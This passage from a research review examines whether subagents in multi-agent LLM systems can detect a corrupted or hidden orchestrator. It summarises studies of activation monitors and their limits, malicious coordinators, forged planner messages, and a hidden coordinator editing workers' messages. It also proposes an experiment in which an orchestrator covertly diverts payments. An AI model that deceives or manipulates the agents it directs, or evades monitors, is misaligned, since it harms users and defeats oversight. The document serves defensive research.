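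Xu and colleagues tested the method against hidden instructions, misleading tool results and false memories, mainly with the open model GPT-OSS-20B. Its F1 score, which combines the share of corrupted agents caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was between 0.92 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The best competing method, which analyses the messages between agents, averaged 0.72 when the agents worked in rounds. Xu and colleagues could also push a corrupted agent's activations back toward the normal average. This cut the attacks' success rate from almost 90% to about 4%, and the agents could keep working.

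The false alarm rate was between 4% and 7%. That is tolerable in the experiments, where up to 40% of the agents were corrupted, but false alarms would far outnumber real ones in systems where corruption is rare.

C cannot use this signal because it receives the orchestrator's text, not its activations. Someone who runs the orchestrator on their own computers could read the activations, but a developer who rents a model over the internet usually cannot. The classifier that Zheng and colleagues used to measure confidence has the same limitation. Xu and colleagues leave open how well their method would work against attackers who know about it and shift the activations gradually. The attacks in their tests were also deliberate, and an orchestrator that accidentally copies an account number from the wrong row may have activations that look normal.

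### Experiments that come close to a faulty orchestrator

Hierarchies have a reputation for resilience mainly because researchers have tested them with an honest agent at the top. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in teams of equals and 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next. In the hierarchical teams, the faulty agent was always a debater or a solver. The judge or critic that gave the final answer was never faulty and could compare answers from several workers, so the result measures the value of having an honest agent at the top.

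In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) placed one malicious agent at random in teams of GPT-4o-mini agents. When that agent subtly changed the question under discussion, accuracy on a programming test fell from 72% to 56% in teams with a coordinator and from 84% to 51% in teams of equals. Because the placement was random, the malicious agent was presumably the coordinator in some runs, but they do not report those runs separately. They suggest that a team may be highly vulnerable when its coordinator is malicious.

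Zheng and colleagues tested a faulty agent in a central position. Six agents could each talk only to a seventh in the middle, and only one of the seven ran on the stronger model. On XSTest, the group got 90% of the questions right when the strong agent was in the middle and 10% when a weak one was. On arithmetic, the score fell only from 90% to 80%. This fits the idea that a bad coordinator does most damage when the other agents cannot check the answer themselves. But each figure comes from ten questions, and the agent in the middle only shared its own answer and did not give the others orders.

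Bappy and colleagues built a pipeline of ten agents in which a planner gives the orders, and fed it false messages from the planner, such as a claim that the task was already complete. These attacks succeeded between 81% and 86% of the time with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, and the pipeline recovered in fewer than 10% of cases. The figures are weak evidence of whether the other agents would have noticed the false message, because it usually ended the job before they ran.

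In a chain of delegation, every agent coordinates the agents after it. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws and Lazou, 2026) studied systems in which each agent does part of a task and delegates the rest. One malicious agent could make up to 100% of tasks fail, or make the models process up to 7.7 times as much text. The paper's defence records every action in a form that no agent can later deny, and a separate auditor searches the record for the culprit. Like PeerReview, this defence relies on evidence collected independently of the agents' own judgement.

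*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether subagents notice a hidden coordinator. In some groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, one agent secretly coordinated the others. It edited and redistributed their messages, and the workers saw the edited versions as automatic updates to team policy. Fukui searched everything the workers said, including their private notes, for words such as "hidden" and "manipulated". None of the 16 matches referred to the coordinator.

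The workers had little chance of noticing the hidden coordinator. Their prompt described them as equal members of the team, and the updates looked as if they came from the system. A keyword search could also miss a worker who expressed suspicion in other words. More importantly, the hidden coordinator was not trying to harm anyone. The workers' code reviews found at least one of three planted errors in every run, with or without the hidden coordinator.

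### The missing experiment

Experiments that corrupt an orchestrator and then measure whether its subagents notice are hard to find. One could use the invoice pipeline with simulated money. The orchestrator would have a fixed secret goal, such as getting 40,000 to account X, and the researchers would vary what the subagents can see:

| What the subagents can see | What the orchestrator does | What the theory predicts |
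|---|---|---|
| Only their own orders | Names X, in the same words an honest orchestrator would use | They are no more suspicious than with an honest orchestrator |
| Their own orders and one another's | Names Y to B and X to C | They can find the conflict, but need signatures to prove who caused it |
| Their own orders and one another's | Names X to both | Comparing orders reveals nothing |
| Their own orders and the supplier record | Names X to both | They can find the conflict with the record |

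The first row tests the experiment itself. If subagents detect the corrupt orchestrator there, its orders must contain some clue that an honest orchestrator's would not, such as an odd phrase or an unnecessary reason. The researchers would then be measuring how poorly their attacker imitates an honest orchestrator.

Every row also needs runs with an honest orchestrator, including some in which a supplier really has changed banks. Otherwise, a subagent that refused every payment would get a perfect score. Reliably distinguishing a 1% false alarm rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 honest runs per condition, whereas the number experiment had 25 games per setting.

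Researchers should record what a subagent does as well as what it notices, because TrustFork shows that an agent can receive a clear contradiction and carry on regardless. C might write in its notes that the account looks wrong and then pay it. It might ask the orchestrator, which would reassure it, or it might tell the user. Only telling the user or holding the payment prevents the loss.

The experiment should also vary authority, as *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* did. The researchers could send C the same order from its orchestrator and from a peer. The difference in how much C obeys would show how much of that obedience comes from the orchestrator's position. Comparing runs where C is warned about compromised orchestrators with runs where they aren't mentioned would give a fairer estimate of the harm warnings do than the number game did.

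The attackers should range from an orchestrator that misreads a decimal point to one that has practised on copies of C. The models should be current, because much of the existing evidence comes from small models or older ones such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Today's best models would probably agree on a number far more often than Qwen3-8B did, and they might also be much better at spotting a strange order. But in the first and third rows of the table, a better model should make no difference against an attacker that lies carefully.
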